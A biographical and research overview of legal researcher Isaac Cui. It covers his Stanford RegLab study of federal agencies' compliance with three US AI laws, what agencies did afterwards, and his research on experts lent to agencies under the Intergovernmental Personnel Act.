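# Isaac Cui: Career and Research on How the US Government Carries Out AI Policy

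## Education and the start of his research at Stanford

Isaac Cui is a legal researcher, trained at Stanford Law School, who has published research on how the United States government carries out its own policy on artificial intelligence (AI). In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (2023), Christie Lawrence, Cui and Daniel Ho examined whether federal agencies had done what three AI laws already in force required. They found public evidence of compliance with fewer than 40 percent of 45 requirements. An earlier account of this research appeared in a Stanford HAI white paper, *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy* (2022). Cui, Ho and colleagues also wrote a law review article, *Governing by Assignment* (2024), about the experts whom universities and nonprofits lend to federal agencies.

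### Education and stated interests

Cui graduated in 2020 from Pomona College in California, where he majored in physics and politics. He edited the *Claremont Journal of Law and Public Policy*, chaired the college's Judicial Council, served as the student body's vice president for academic affairs and mentored physics students, according to the Marshall Scholarship's profile *Isaac Cui*.

In the spring of his second year, he interned in Washington at the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, which enforces federal laws against discrimination, including in voting. He took classes at night. The Supreme Court was then hearing cases on partisan gerrymandering, the drawing of electoral districts to favour one party, and Cui followed them closely. He later said in an interview for Pomona College's *Isaac Cui '20 Heading to Stanford Law as a Knight-Hennessy Scholar* that he was "blown away"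 by the division's voting rights work.

Cui had meant to go directly from Pomona to law school. Then a professor told him about the Marshall Scholarship, which pays for American graduates to study in the United Kingdom, and he applied, partly out of curiosity about British constitutional law. He planned to study regulation and electoral democracy. He took two master's degrees at the London School of Economics, one in regulation and one in applied social data science, which uses statistics and programming to study social questions.

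Cui entered Stanford Law School in autumn 2022 as a Knight-Hennessy Scholar, part of a programme that supports Stanford graduate students and offers them leadership workshops and projects alongside their degrees. He told Pomona College that he wanted to become a public interest lawyer, representing people or causes that could not otherwise pay for a lawyer. He had not decided where to work, but was considering public defence, a public interest firm and government. He found civil rights work, "in particular voting rights", most compelling. Knight-Hennessy Scholars' *Isaac Cui* lists his interest as the law of democracy, while the white paper, published in December 2022, lists his research interests as bureaucratic behaviour and regulation.

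Stanford lists Cui in its law class of 2025. In his last year there, he received the school's Leon M. Cain Community Leadership Award for contributions to the law school community and was named to a national honour roll for pro bono (unpaid) legal work. Stanford Law School's *SLS Students and Faculty Honored with Awards, Fellowships* (2025) reports both honours.

### RegLab and his co-authors

Cui's AI research began at Stanford's Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab, or RegLab, which brings lawyers, social scientists and computer scientists together to work with government agencies on data and AI. Ho, who had been working with agencies, founded it around 2019. He argues that "government cannot govern AI if it doesn't understand AI." In Stanford Law School's podcast *AI in Government and Governing AI* (2024), he said he founded the lab because the technology was taking off while government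 fell further behind in the expertise and equipment needed to deal with it. He noted that around 80 percent of federal spending on information technology went to keeping old systems running, some of them on code from 1959.

In one of the lab's projects, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, wanted to know whether machine learning could help it find tax evasion. The researchers also wanted to know whether such a system would treat racial groups differently. This was hard to test because tax returns do not record race, and they spent about a year developing a method. When they applied it to audits selected by the IRS's existing system, rather than by any new AI, they found that the agency audited Black taxpayers at about three to five times the rate of other taxpayers. Differences in underreporting did little to explain the gap. Audits of people claiming the earned income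 tax credit, a benefit for lower-income workers, accounted for much of it, and the IRS later announced an overhaul of how it audits those claims.

RegLab's director, Ho, has a law degree and a doctorate and is a professor of law and of political science at Stanford, with a courtesy appointment in computer science. He is also associate director of the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), according to its profile *Daniel E. Ho*. In 2023 he sat on the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, which advises the president.

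Lawrence worked in AI policy for several years before law school. She worked at the State Department and at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary body that advised Congress and the president, where her post was director for research and analysis, according to Stanford RegLab's *Christie Lawrence*. She studied for her law degree alongside a master's in public policy at Harvard, and said on the podcast that she chose law because so many policy questions had forced her to defer to the lawyers.

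HAI, a university-wide institute separate from RegLab, funds research on AI and publishes policy papers. It published the 2022 white paper in collaboration with the lab. The paper describes Cui as a RegLab affiliate, and HAI lists him as one of the paper's three authors. His page on the institute's website, Stanford HAI's *Issac Cui*, misspells his first name and links only to the white paper.

According to Stanford Law School's *RegLab Students Make an Impact with Award-Winning Scholarship on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the project grew out of asking what the government could realistically do to keep up with AI and whether it was doing it. Lawrence and Cui led the work of identifying each legal duty and looking for proof that someone had carried it out. Ho advised them and co-wrote the 2023 paper, which won a best paper award at a conference on AI, ethics and society in Montreal.

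RegLab had done this kind of search before. Before any law required agencies to list their uses of AI, Ho and a group of law and computer science students had compiled such a list for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work. The work took a large team, partly because someone had to decide whether each tool counted as machine learning.

### The three laws

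Lawrence, Cui and Ho examined three laws, two of which are executive orders and one a statute. An executive order is a written instruction from the president telling executive branch officials to take or stop some action. Each order has a number, appears in the *Federal Register* (the government's official journal) and cites the legal authority the president relies on, according to Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* (2025). A statute is an act of Congress, which normally becomes law when the president signs it.

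Executive orders and statutes both bind federal agencies, within limits. A president can issue an order alone, and a later president can revoke it alone, but changing a statute takes another statute. Only Congress can appropriate funds, so the White House may give an agency many new duties with no budget for staff to carry them out.

Much of the work under all three laws fell to two central offices. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's executive office, oversees agencies' spending and management and issues memoranda with specific instructions for carrying out general commands. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) sets the rules for federal hiring and defines the categories of federal jobs. If either office is late, other agencies may have to wait, because they cannot follow guidance that OMB has not written or recruit into a job category that OPM has not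 created.

The earliest of the laws is Executive Order 13,859, here called the AI Leadership Order. President Donald Trump signed it on February 11, 2019, and the opening of the White House's *Executive Order 13859* (2019) describes continued American leadership in AI as "of paramount importance" to the country's economic and national security. It set agencies six objectives:

- invest in AI research and development
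- make government data, models and computing resources more widely available
- reduce barriers to the use of AI
- see that technical standards protect against attack and reflect federal priorities
- train an AI workforce
- develop a presidential memorandum on protecting the American advantage in AI

Most of these are broad aims, and it would be hard to tell when an agency had met one. But the order also contained duties that an outsider can check. The most important for Cui's research required agencies with regulatory powers to publish an Agency AI Plan describing their authority over AI and how they intend to use that authority. OMB later issued a memorandum with instructions for these plans.

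Doubts about how agencies would carry out the order arose early. *The American AI Initiative*, an assessment from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, noted that the order came with no funding and few details on how departments were to implement it.

Trump signed Executive Order 13,960, the Trustworthy AI Order, on December 3, 2020. It dealt with the government's own use of AI, whereas the AI Leadership Order dealt mostly with the economy and research. (The white paper calls the Trustworthy AI Order the "AI in Government Order", which is easy to confuse with the statute described below.) According to the White House's summary, *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2020), the order was meant to help agencies deliver services more effectively while fostering public trust in AI.

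The order set nine principles for any AI that an agency designs, buys or uses. The AI should be lawful; driven by performance; accurate, reliable and effective; safe, secure and resilient; understandable; responsible and traceable; regularly monitored; transparent; and accountable. OMB had to write guidance on putting these principles into practice. Other provisions aimed to bring more people with AI skills into government. Each agency also had to compile and publish an AI use case inventory, a list of the ways in which it uses AI. Congress later also made the inventory a legal requirement in the defence authorisation act for 2023.

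The statute is the AI in Government Act of 2020, which Congress passed as part of a much larger law. It required OMB to issue guidance on how agencies should use and buy AI and how to assess and reduce bias in it. It called for an official category of federal AI jobs, known as an occupational series, and for a plan for the workforce agencies would need. It also created a centre of expertise to help agencies adopt AI, housed at the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing and shared services for the rest of the government.

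A later provision, printed in CustomsMobile's *Historical and Revision Notes*, requires the director of OMB to consider the principles of the Trustworthy AI Order when writing the guidance required by the AI in Government Act. It also directs OMB to the recommendations of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, Lawrence's former employer.

### State capacity

State capacity, a government's ability to carry out the policies it has adopted, connects these laws to Cui's research. It depends on staff, expertise, money and leadership. Lawrence and colleagues separate it from two other questions that writers on regulation discuss: how large a part the state should play compared with industry, and which legal tools it should use. A country could answer both questions well and still fail to carry out its policies if nobody in the responsible agency has the time or knowledge to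 do the work.

Political scientists had already found effects of this kind outside AI. Lawrence and colleagues cite a study by Bolton, Potter and Thrower of 22,000 regulations submitted for review to an office within OMB. The study found that vacant leadership posts, thin staffing and heavy workloads in that office made it harder for presidents to advance even the rules they cared about most. The government also has difficulty finding people who understand AI. The 2023 paper quotes an estimate that 60 percent of new PhD graduates in machine learning in 2020 went into industry, 24 percent into academic posts and fewer than 2 percent into government.

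Because capacity is hard to observe directly, Lawrence, Cui and Ho studied whether agencies had complied with the three laws. The laws set definite tasks, many with deadlines and some with a duty to publish the result, so an outsider could check whether the result was there. Cui told Stanford Law School that if agencies systematically failed to meet such requirements "when no one was watching", the failure might reflect constraints on the agencies, either a shortage of resources or a failure by their leaders to make AI a priority. A missing document can also mean that an agency did the work but never published it, or that it did not believe the rule applied to it, and a researcher searching public records cannot always tell which.

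## The 2023 paper's explanation and what agencies did next

For their 2022 white paper, Lawrence, Cui and Ho searched public records for evidence that agencies had met 45 requirements in the three laws, and could confirm fewer than 40 percent of them. The conference paper they presented in August 2023 uses the same search and adds mostly argument about why so much was missing and how far their method could support that explanation. It also reports which agencies had published something since the white paper.

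### Weak agencies and vague orders

Lawrence and colleagues argue mainly that agencies did not have the technical expertise, staff or committed leaders to do what the laws asked. They draw on several older ideas from political science. Huber argued that a superior has trouble punishing an agency for failing at a task it never had the means to do. Other scholars focus on motive. They suggest that an agency with many tasks and many superiors may neglect whatever nobody enforces, and may ignore orders that seem remote from its main business. Lawrence and colleagues think all of these ideas help to explain the record, though only Huber's is strictly about capacity. An agency with plenty of data scientists, for example, could still neglect an inventory that nobody was going to check. They favour capacity partly because research on front-line officials has more often traced failed policies to a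 lack of means than to ideological opposition.

Vague orders made the work harder because each agency had to decide for itself whether an order applied to it and what it had to report. The AI Leadership Order let the heads of a White House committee determine which agencies it covered, but the committee never published a list. The authors asked one of its members and got no answer.

The AI use case inventories had similar problems. When an agency published nothing, readers couldn't tell whether it had no AI or had ignored the order, because the official guidance didn't tell agencies without AI to say so. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) did post a statement that it had no relevant uses. But RegLab had earlier listed AI at the department, and the authors still saw strong evidence of it when they looked again.

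Departments also contain many smaller agencies, and most published one inventory for everything under them. A bureau missing from the inventory might have had no AI, or it might never have replied to headquarters. The Energy Department listed 45 uses: 34 from Idaho National Laboratory, ten from its Office of Electricity and one from Brookhaven National Laboratory. Yet in 2020 its fossil energy office had advertised "over 60 AI-enabled projects underway", though many of these may have been research, and the order exempted AI research and development. Each of the three offices on the list gave a single contact person for all its uses, so the authors suspected that these offices had put somebody in charge of the task and that the others had not.

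The order's definition of AI, borrowed from an earlier defence act, covers, among other things, techniques "designed to approximate a cognitive task". The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) listed 36 uses related to scientific research, out of 49 for the whole Commerce Department. Customs and Border Protection left out the facial recognition system it uses on travellers, although it had already built a public website about it. The order also exempted AI inside common commercial products. The authors doubted that this made sense, because an agency might rely on a common product such as ChatGPT for something important.

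They made three recommendations:

- The White House and Congress should specify which agencies and sub-agencies must comply, which kinds of AI count and how to interpret silence.
- If capacity is the problem, Congress should pay for technical expertise. (Temporary postings from universities, the subject of Cui's later research, are another way to get it.)
- Senior officials at the White House and in the agencies should lead the work and use it for planning. The Energy Department had filled every section of its Agency AI Plan with the word "None", which met the requirement and planned nothing.

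### From missing documents to missing capacity

Lawrence and colleagues did not check whether agencies with more technical staff published more inventories, which would have tested the capacity explanation more directly. Their figures allow a rough comparison. Of 22 agencies under the Chief Financial Officers Act, a 1990 law that gave OMB more authority over the finances of major agencies, 17 had published an inventory or declared that they had no uses, a far higher rate than among agencies in general. The capacity explanation would predict this, because these agencies are mostly large and have more staff. But they also get more attention from the White House, so the comparison cannot show whether other agencies lacked the means to publish or the pressure to do so.

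The 2023 paper does not rule out other explanations. Officials may put less effort into a policy they expect to be short-lived, and Trump signed the Trustworthy AI Order a month after losing the 2020 election. OMB's instructions for the Agency AI Plans also came out after that election, and the plans were due under the next president. But this can't be the full explanation, because all four dated requirements in the AI in Government Act, a statute, also went unmet.

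Agencies also have their own reasons to publish. NOAA's list of 36 uses may have helped show the public why it needed money for AI, which it later received. The list's length could therefore reflect a loose definition or an agency advertising its work. Lawrence and colleagues accept that the differences between agencies need more study but maintain that the overall result still indicates a general lack of capacity. That conclusion seems reasonable for the government as a whole but much less secure for any single agency.

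The 2023 paper discusses several objections to its method. One is that agencies may have done work they did not publish. The paper responds that many missed deadlines are still telling in a field that moves so fast, and that an inventory trained researchers cannot find is not informing the public. This response is hard to dispute as a point about transparency, but it is weaker as a point about agencies' capacity.

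The headline figure also gives every provision equal weight, so a duty to "consider" something counts as much as a government-wide job category. The authors agree that provisions differ in importance and note that several of the most important ones were among those missing. They published their line-by-line results so that readers could judge particular items. The tally also counts one delay twice, because OMB missed its deadline for a memorandum and agencies then missed their April 2022 deadline for the plans that had to follow it.

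Cui and his coauthors concede that agencies may miss deadlines just as often in other fields, and they knew of few comparable studies outside AI. They argue that the shortfall matters anyway because AI is so consequential. If agencies miss deadlines in every field, low capacity could still be the cause, but it would be a general weakness that hiring AI specialists would only partly fix.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, soon examined many of the same issues, and it could interview officials as well as read what they had published. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) covers 23 major civilian agencies. Ten had met all the AI requirements specific to them, twelve had met some and one was exempt. GAO also found that OMB had not issued its guidance, that OPM had not created or updated a job category for AI work, and that the White House science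 office had not told agencies which of them had to plan for regulating AI. So in some of the most important cases, the required work had not been done, rather than done and left unpublished. The audit also supports the complaint about definitions, because two agencies had listed tools that they later decided were not AI.

### Whether more mandates would help

Lawrence and colleagues want clearer rules as well as more staff. Jennifer Pahlka, a senior fellow at the Niskanen Center think tank in Washington, is much more sceptical about rules. She argues in *AI meets the cascade of rigidity* (2024) that ordering an agency to do something does not help the agency do it. In her account, agencies must obey every mandate accumulated over decades, whatever the current president's or Congress's priorities, and their few technical staff spend more time reporting on their work than doing it.

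Pahlka's "cascade" is the way guidance becomes a little stricter each time an office rewrites it and passes it down the hierarchy. Managers who lack the knowledge to judge an exception choose the most cautious reading, because nobody will blame them for it. For example, a federal security law lets teams choose from about 300 controls, but in practice they routinely have to implement all of them. As guidance on AI began to spread, one official told researchers that certain programmes sending data to the agency could not use "algorithms", a ban that would have covered basic mathematical analysis.

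Pahlka would rather remove constraints and build up staff. She agrees with Lawrence and colleagues that agencies need capable people, and Ho has himself warned about excessive procedure. Pahlka cites an article in which he and Nicholas Bagley discussed the Postal Service's handwriting-reading machines, which date from the 1960s and which new AI safeguards might have covered. Pahlka and Lawrence's group disagree about how detailed instructions to agencies should be. Lawrence and colleagues think a precise mandate saves an agency the trouble of interpreting it, while Pahlka expects lower offices to turn precise guidance into a checklist. An inventory is less demanding than the safeguards that worry her most, such as public consultations and equity studies that can take years, but a small agency with no AI staff still has to find someone to compile one.

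### Agencies that published after the white paper

By July 2023 more agencies had posted an inventory or an explanation. Lawrence and colleagues name eight: the departments of Education, Housing and Urban Development (HUD), the Interior, the Treasury and Transportation, the General Services Administration, the Small Business Administration (SBA) and OPM. This list somewhat overstates the change, because they had already counted Interior and Transportation as having inventories in 2022, and HUD had already posted its statement that it had no uses. They still marked HUD and the SBA as non-compliant in 2023 because there was strong evidence that both had AI.

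The white paper may have prompted some of this, but the timing does not prove it. The inventories were months overdue, and agencies had to update them every year anyway. Congress also wrote the inventory requirement into law in December 2022, the month the white paper came out. All but one of the agencies known to have published inventories afterwards were covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act. The authors take this as a possible sign that White House pressure matters, and say only that their own work may have helped.

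They also warned against treating compliance as the goal. They were interested in inventories as a sign that agencies were thinking about their AI. If agencies publish inventories only to satisfy whoever is counting, the count no longer shows whether they are prepared.

In *Who Governs Government AI?*, an analysis for the Federation of American Scientists, Langevin (2026) cites the study's main figures as evidence that agencies have long struggled to apply their own policies consistently. Langevin calls it a study of "Biden-era" practices. The check took place under President Joe Biden, but all three laws date from Trump's first term. GAO's 2023 audit overlaps heavily with the study, though overlap alone does not show that the auditors relied on it.

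### Guidance and hiring since 2023

Biden signed a much broader AI order, Executive Order 14,110, in October 2023. In March 2024, OMB issued a memorandum, M-24-10, on agencies' use of AI. The AI in Government Act had required guidance of this kind by October 2021. When GAO checked in May 2024, OMB had met most of that requirement but had not given agencies a template for their plans.

The memorandum lasted about a year. Trump revoked Biden's order after returning to office in January 2025, and in April OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21. The new memorandum kept the inventories and the chief AI officers, and it still requires testing and an impact assessment before an agency deploys AI for consequential decisions. But Langevin finds that it gives agencies more discretion. It dropped the specific requirement to notify the public and the right to opt out, exempted some small pilot projects from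 the full safeguards, and made waivers easier to justify. Each agency must also publish a strategy and a compliance plan, and most did so in September and October 2025. The plans show that the Department of Homeland Security has its own framework for identifying risky systems, while the much smaller Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency was still developing a process for waivers. Langevin expects protections to differ according to each agency's resources, which is the problem Lawrence and colleagues described.

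OPM's progress on AI jobs was slow. In February 2024 it began surveying federal employees who do AI work, to help define the skills their jobs need, according to Nextgov's *OPM pushes ahead on AI workforce policy, but key deliverables are overdue* (2024). By May it had estimated the number of AI positions and forecast future ones, but it had still not created or updated the job category that the statute required by July 2022.

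OPM and OMB did much better with Biden's order. In another report titled *Artificial Intelligence*, GAO examined 13 of the order's management and hiring requirements and judged that the responsible offices had fully implemented all of them by June 2024, about eight months after Biden signed the order. The same offices had missed the older statute's deadlines by years. This suggests that pressure from a sitting president matters a good deal, and it supports the 2023 paper's emphasis on leadership more than its emphasis on expertise.

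Federal AI hiring rose and then fell. The Biden administration expected to hire about 250 AI specialists and supporting staff by summer 2024 and planned to hire 500 more over the following year. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts 318 federal job listings that mentioned AI skills in 2024, but only 160 for full-time roles requiring AI expertise between January 2025 and its publication in April 2026. Cuts to the federal workforce in early 2025 may also have removed some recent recruits, who were easier to dismiss. The Trump administration has since announced the US Tech Force, which brings people into government for two years.

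The table lists the main items that Lawrence, Cui and Ho found missing or could not confirm in 2022, with the latest position on each. They include a roadmap and an inventory of rotation programmes, both of which the Trustworthy AI Order had required. GAO's updates on several of them date from 2024.

| Missing or unconfirmed in late 2022 | Latest position |
|---|---|
| OMB guidance on agencies' use of AI | Closed: OMB issued it in 2024 and replaced it in 2025 |
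| OMB's public roadmap for AI policy | Closed: GAO accepted Biden's order as the roadmap, but Trump later revoked the order |
| Estimate of federal AI jobs | Closed by May 2024 |
| Inventory of rotation programmes that could spread AI expertise | Closed: OPM published it in February 2024 |
| Official category of AI jobs | Open in May 2024 |
| List of agencies that must write an Agency AI Plan | Open in July 2024; the White House science office rejected GAO's recommendation |
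| Agency AI Plans | Agriculture, Homeland Security and the Interior still had work to do in 2024 |
| AI use case inventories | Far more agencies publish them, but many entries lack required information |

### The inventories by 2026

The inventories have changed most. The Advancing American AI Act, part of the 2023 defence act, now requires them, and they cover more agencies than before. The Federal Reserve Board, which the Trustworthy AI Order exempted as an independent regulator, now publishes its own *AI Use Case Inventory*.

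OMB's combined inventory for 2025 contains 3,611 uses from 56 agencies, up 105 percent from 1,757 the year before, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that about half, 1,818, were in operation or in pilots. Brookings reports growth of 69 percent, which implies a 2024 total of more than 2,100, and counts 41 agencies with uses to report. The two agency counts would be consistent if the other 15 agencies had filed empty inventories, as Lawrence and colleagues wanted agencies without AI to do.

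Part of the growth comes from better reporting, since OMB clarified its instructions in 2024 and 2025. The trade publication FedScoop asked Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings whether the rise reflected improved reporting or new uses, and she replied, "It's probably both and also NASA." NASA's list had grown by roughly 2,260 percent in a year, to 425 uses.

The inventories are still late and incomplete. FedScoop reported that the administration's internal deadlines for the 2025 inventories were in November and December of that year, and that the first fell during a government shutdown. OMB did not publish the combined list until April 2026. Brookings found that some offices were still unsure what to report and in how much detail. For "high-impact" uses, which are a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people, agencies must give extra information, such as how they tested the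 system and how someone can appeal. Agencies left out some of this information for more than 85 percent of the high-impact uses in operation.

The SBA, one of the eight agencies that the 2023 paper named as having responded, did not publish an actual inventory until March 2026. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), officials could not determine why the agency had not published earlier ones, citing missing documentation and turnover among responsible staff. This is closer to direct evidence for the capacity explanation than anything Lawrence and colleagues could get from public searches. Pahlka's argument also fits the SBA, which in March 2025 paused all its use of AI to review whether it complied with new executive orders. A year later, the pause still covered everything except seven pilot or pre-pilot projects. A bill in Congress would require the SBA to carry out GAO's recommendation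 to set up procedures for reporting its AI.

In September 2026 the SBA's inspector general reported that the agency still had no finished AI strategy and had not convened its AI governance board, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The agency's inventory also omitted a pilot project to detect fraud in pandemic loans. The inspector general believed the project met OMB's definition of high-impact AI because it could flag a borrower's loan as fraudulent. SBA managers disagreed, but the agency accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including one to develop a better process for identifying high-impact uses.

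## Research on experts lent to federal agencies

Federal agencies that cannot hire AI specialists can sometimes borrow them under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 (IPA), which lets universities, nonprofits and other governments lend their employees to the federal government. In December 2022 Politico reported that Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was helping fund dozens of jobs in the Biden administration under this law to influence AI policy. The following month Senator Chuck Grassley opened a review of how agencies were using the law. He demanded full public transparency and argued that the postings raised conflicts of interest, because Schmidt funded the nonprofit that covered the salaries and had large investments in technology companies.

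Cui and colleagues open *Governing by Assignment*, in volume 173 of the *University of Pennsylvania Law Review*, with this dispute. The four authors are listed alphabetically, so Cui's name coming first does not show that he led the work. His co-authors besides Ho are Olivia Martin, then a Stanford student of law and economics, and Anne Joseph O'Connell, a Stanford law professor who has written about acting officials. The four think the IPA deserves scrutiny, but that critics wrongly treat it as a single practice. A professor who analyses data for a few hours a week raises different problems from one who runs part of the Justice Department.

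### How an assignment works

An IPA assignment requires a written agreement between the agency, the person and the person's employer. It can last up to two years, full-time or part-time, and the agency can usually extend it for two more. Ho, O'Connell and Cui point out in *Talent exchanges for state governments*, a 2023 brief for the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, that the standard form asks for only a paragraph on the reason for the assignment and the work involved. The assignment must be of concern to both the agency and the employer and should serve "a sound public purpose", according to the Department of Energy's *An Introduction to Intergovernmental Personnel Act Assignments*.

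Most people who come into government this way are "detailees", who remain employees of their university or nonprofit. The home employer normally keeps paying the detailee's salary, and the agency may reimburse all, part or none of it. A detailee is considered a government employee under federal ethics laws but not under most other federal employment rules, so detailees typically don't count toward caps on an agency's staff. Less often, the agency appoints the person to a regular federal job and pays them on the federal scale. Either the agency or the home employer can end an assignment at any time, and it ends automatically if the person leaves the home employer.

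### Four uses of the law

Congress passed the IPA mainly to help state and local governments, which were growing fast and running many new federal programmes. In the early 1970s most assignees were federal employees sent to states and towns, where they set up pollution controls, trained legislators and ran summer camps. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made 205 such postings between 1984 and 1988. When Native American tribes took over hospitals from the federal Indian Health Service, assignments let the existing staff stay on with federal pay and benefits. Cui and colleagues call this use "localism". It has largely disappeared, and the EPA had only 18 assignees in the three years to May 2019.

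After 1975, more people came into federal agencies on loan than went out, and by the late 1980s nearly nine in ten of those coming in were academics. Many filled ordinary staff jobs. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds research and wants people who know the latest work in each field, had 58 assignees in 1989. By 2022, assignees made up 12.3 percent of its full-time-equivalent staff.

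The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, one of the offices Grassley wrote to, also borrows many staff. It had four IPA assignees in 2020, under Trump. A public records request later revealed 32 assignments approved between January 2021 and August 2022, and 18 of those assignees came from organisations other than universities. The increase may be smaller than it looks, because the first figure is a snapshot and the second is a running total. Assignments can also let an office start work before Congress has funded it. The original staff of President Barack Obama's behavioural science team, known as the "nudge unit", were all assignees.

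Some assignees have held senior posts. Lynne Parker was on an IPA agreement while she served as National AI Director and deputy chief technology officer at the White House. Stanford economist Susan Athey became chief economist of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division and helped lead its work on new merger guidelines. Stanford law professor Pamela Karlan ran the department's Civil Rights Division, where Cui had once interned, for several months in 2021 while the administration waited for the Senate to confirm its nominee.

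Agencies also borrow researchers for single projects, often part-time. The IRS, the federal tax agency, brings in outside academics to work with its data through a programme built on the IPA. A 2018 law, the Evidence Act, increased demand for this by requiring agencies to plan research on whether their policies work, without giving them money to do it. The General Services Administration pays the equivalent of $62 to $88 an hour for academics on such projects, compared with an average of $239 for contractors doing similar evaluation work. Part of that gap may be overhead that contractors charge for and universities absorb.

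### Why agencies borrow, and what officials said

Federal spending nearly quadrupled in real terms between 1970 and 2020, while the number of civilian employees hardly grew. Hiring through the competitive process took an average of 106 days in 2017, about three times as long as in private companies. More than half of searches that use a competitive exam end with nobody hired. The highest base salary on the main federal pay scale was $152,771 in 2023, well below what many AI specialists could earn elsewhere. During Trump's first term, the Senate took an average of 115 days to confirm a nominee to a senior post, more than twice as long as under Ronald Reagan.

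Cui and colleagues show why these pressures would make the IPA attractive to a manager, though they don't claim that the pressures explain exactly when each use of it arose. Their interviews with unnamed current and former officials add detail about how managers think. One official who had been an assignee said that agencies may avoid competitive hiring because they fear having to take a candidate they don't want. The same person had done nearly everything an acting head of office could do. Another described a plan to bring in assignees one at a time, show the agency that they were useful, and only then propose a whole team to the personnel office. A third said that NASA restricts assignees from sitting on the committees that select missions.

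The authors cite at least seven interviews, too few to show how common any of this is. They also looked at about 175 assignments found through records requests and news stories. Many of the people assigned had titles such as "adviser" or "program manager", which suggests that posts like Karlan's are unusual, but nobody publishes a full list to check this against.

### The legal risks of a data project and a senior post

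The Constitution requires "officers" of the United States to be appointed in specific ways. In *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), the Supreme Court defined an officer as someone who holds a continuing position established by law and exercises significant authority. A professor who analyses tax records part-time meets neither condition, because the agreement creates the job, the job ends with the project, and the results bind nobody. The head of a Justice Department division could well meet both conditions.

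Such a posting can still be lawful. Cui and colleagues reason that even a very senior assignee is normally an "inferior" officer, because someone above supervises the work, and a department head may appoint inferior officers. The difficulty arises when a department delegates the approval to someone lower. The Interior Department has delegated it to the heads of its bureaus, and one bureau, the US Geological Survey, has delegated it further to office chiefs and some managers. The Justice Department sends its assignments to the deputy attorney general, who may not rank high enough to approve a post like Karlan's.

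Karlan's case shows how much an assignee can do within the rules. She could not call herself the "acting" head of the division, but written delegations gave her most of the head's duties. She was the most senior Justice Department official to sign one civil complaint. Regulations still reserved some prosecution decisions for a confirmed head.

Agencies disagree about lesser powers too. The housing department, HUD, does not let detailees supervise federal employees, while the Geological Survey does. White House guidance reserves "inherently governmental" work, such as setting policy or choosing who gets a grant, for federal employees. The authors think this limit was written for contractors and doesn't apply to assignees, though the Defense Department's inspector general took the opposite view in the 1990s. If the authors are wrong, agencies can fix the problem fairly simply by having a federal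 employee make the final decision.

Outside pay is the easiest part of the Schmidt dispute to defend in law, though it looks the worst. A federal statute generally bars federal employees from taking a salary from anyone but the government, but the IPA expressly allows an assignee's home employer to pay. Cui and colleagues saw one constitutional threat at the time they wrote. A federal appeals court had ruled against the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau because its money did not come through Congress's regular spending process, and the same reasoning might have applied to assignees paid by outsiders. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in May 2024.

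Conflicts of interest have caused more trouble in practice. The law bars officials from working on a particular matter in which they or their employer have a financial interest, and every assignee has an outside employer. In the 1990s a manager on loan to the Defense Department from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory directed $40.8 million in procurement, of which about $11 million went to Livermore. The office sought a waiver only after the manager had started work. Between 2011 and 2014 an assignee ran the policy division of HUD's public housing office while she was deputy director of a nonprofit that represented the organisations her division regulated.

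Academics on leave from a university are allowed to work on general rules that affect it, such as a regulation on research grants, but part-time assignees don't get this exemption because they aren't on leave. Cui and colleagues still see little risk of a conflict of interest in most data projects, because basic research doesn't usually single out particular companies or people, and they don't think access to government data counts as a financial interest.

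Outsiders have trouble checking any of this. Around 1980, OPM, the federal personnel office, required a copy of every agreement. It lost its dedicated IPA office after Congress cut the law's grant programmes in 1981. By 1989 it had two full-time posts for IPA work, and in 1996 it stopped requiring copies of agreements. Whether assignees must publish their finances depends on the position they fill, and a detailee whose duties were created for one project generally doesn't have to.

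### Proposed reforms

Cui and colleagues want stricter rules for senior assignees and easier ones for technical projects. Department heads would personally approve anyone who fills a continuing post with real authority. Data scientists would not need this approval, because waiting for it would destroy the speed that makes the IPA useful. OPM would report each year how many assignees there are and how much of their pay agencies cover on average. For senior assignees, it would also publish names, positions, home institutions and pay arrangements. When congressional auditors asked OPM to collect fuller data in 2022, it objected that this would be a burden and would discourage agencies from using the law.

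To encourage projects, OPM and the federal ethics office could issue a joint rule saying that part-time assignments are allowed and that continuing to work with a home institution is not automatically a conflict. Some agencies believe otherwise. The authors worry that a badly drafted rule could upset arrangements that now work, so they also suggest a voluntary matching service, run by the General Services Administration, to pair academics with agencies' projects. They also propose having academics advise on AI contracts without the power to sign them, and opening assignments to skilled people living in the United States on temporary visas.

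Ho, O'Connell and Cui also want the federal government to resume lending experts to the states. States have few programs for borrowing staff. In a survey of all 50, they found only two whose laws clearly let both universities and nonprofits lend staff to state government. The model law in the SIEPR brief forbids using borrowed staff as a way to lay off permanent employees.

### Whether borrowing beats going without

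Cui and colleagues end the article's abstract by claiming that governing by assignment is "vastly superior to not governing at all". That is hard to deny, but it sets a low bar, since an agency without an assignee may instead hire more slowly, pay a contractor or give the work to a career official. Elsewhere they are more careful and say only that in some instances the alternative is no governing.

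The claim is strong for a data project. The Evidence Act provided no funding, contractors cost far more, and a federal supervisor can decide what to do with the findings. The claim is much weaker for a senior post. If Karlan had stayed at Stanford, somebody else would have run the Civil Rights Division. The administration got a leader of its choice before the Senate had voted, which may be useful but has little to do with a shortage of expertise.

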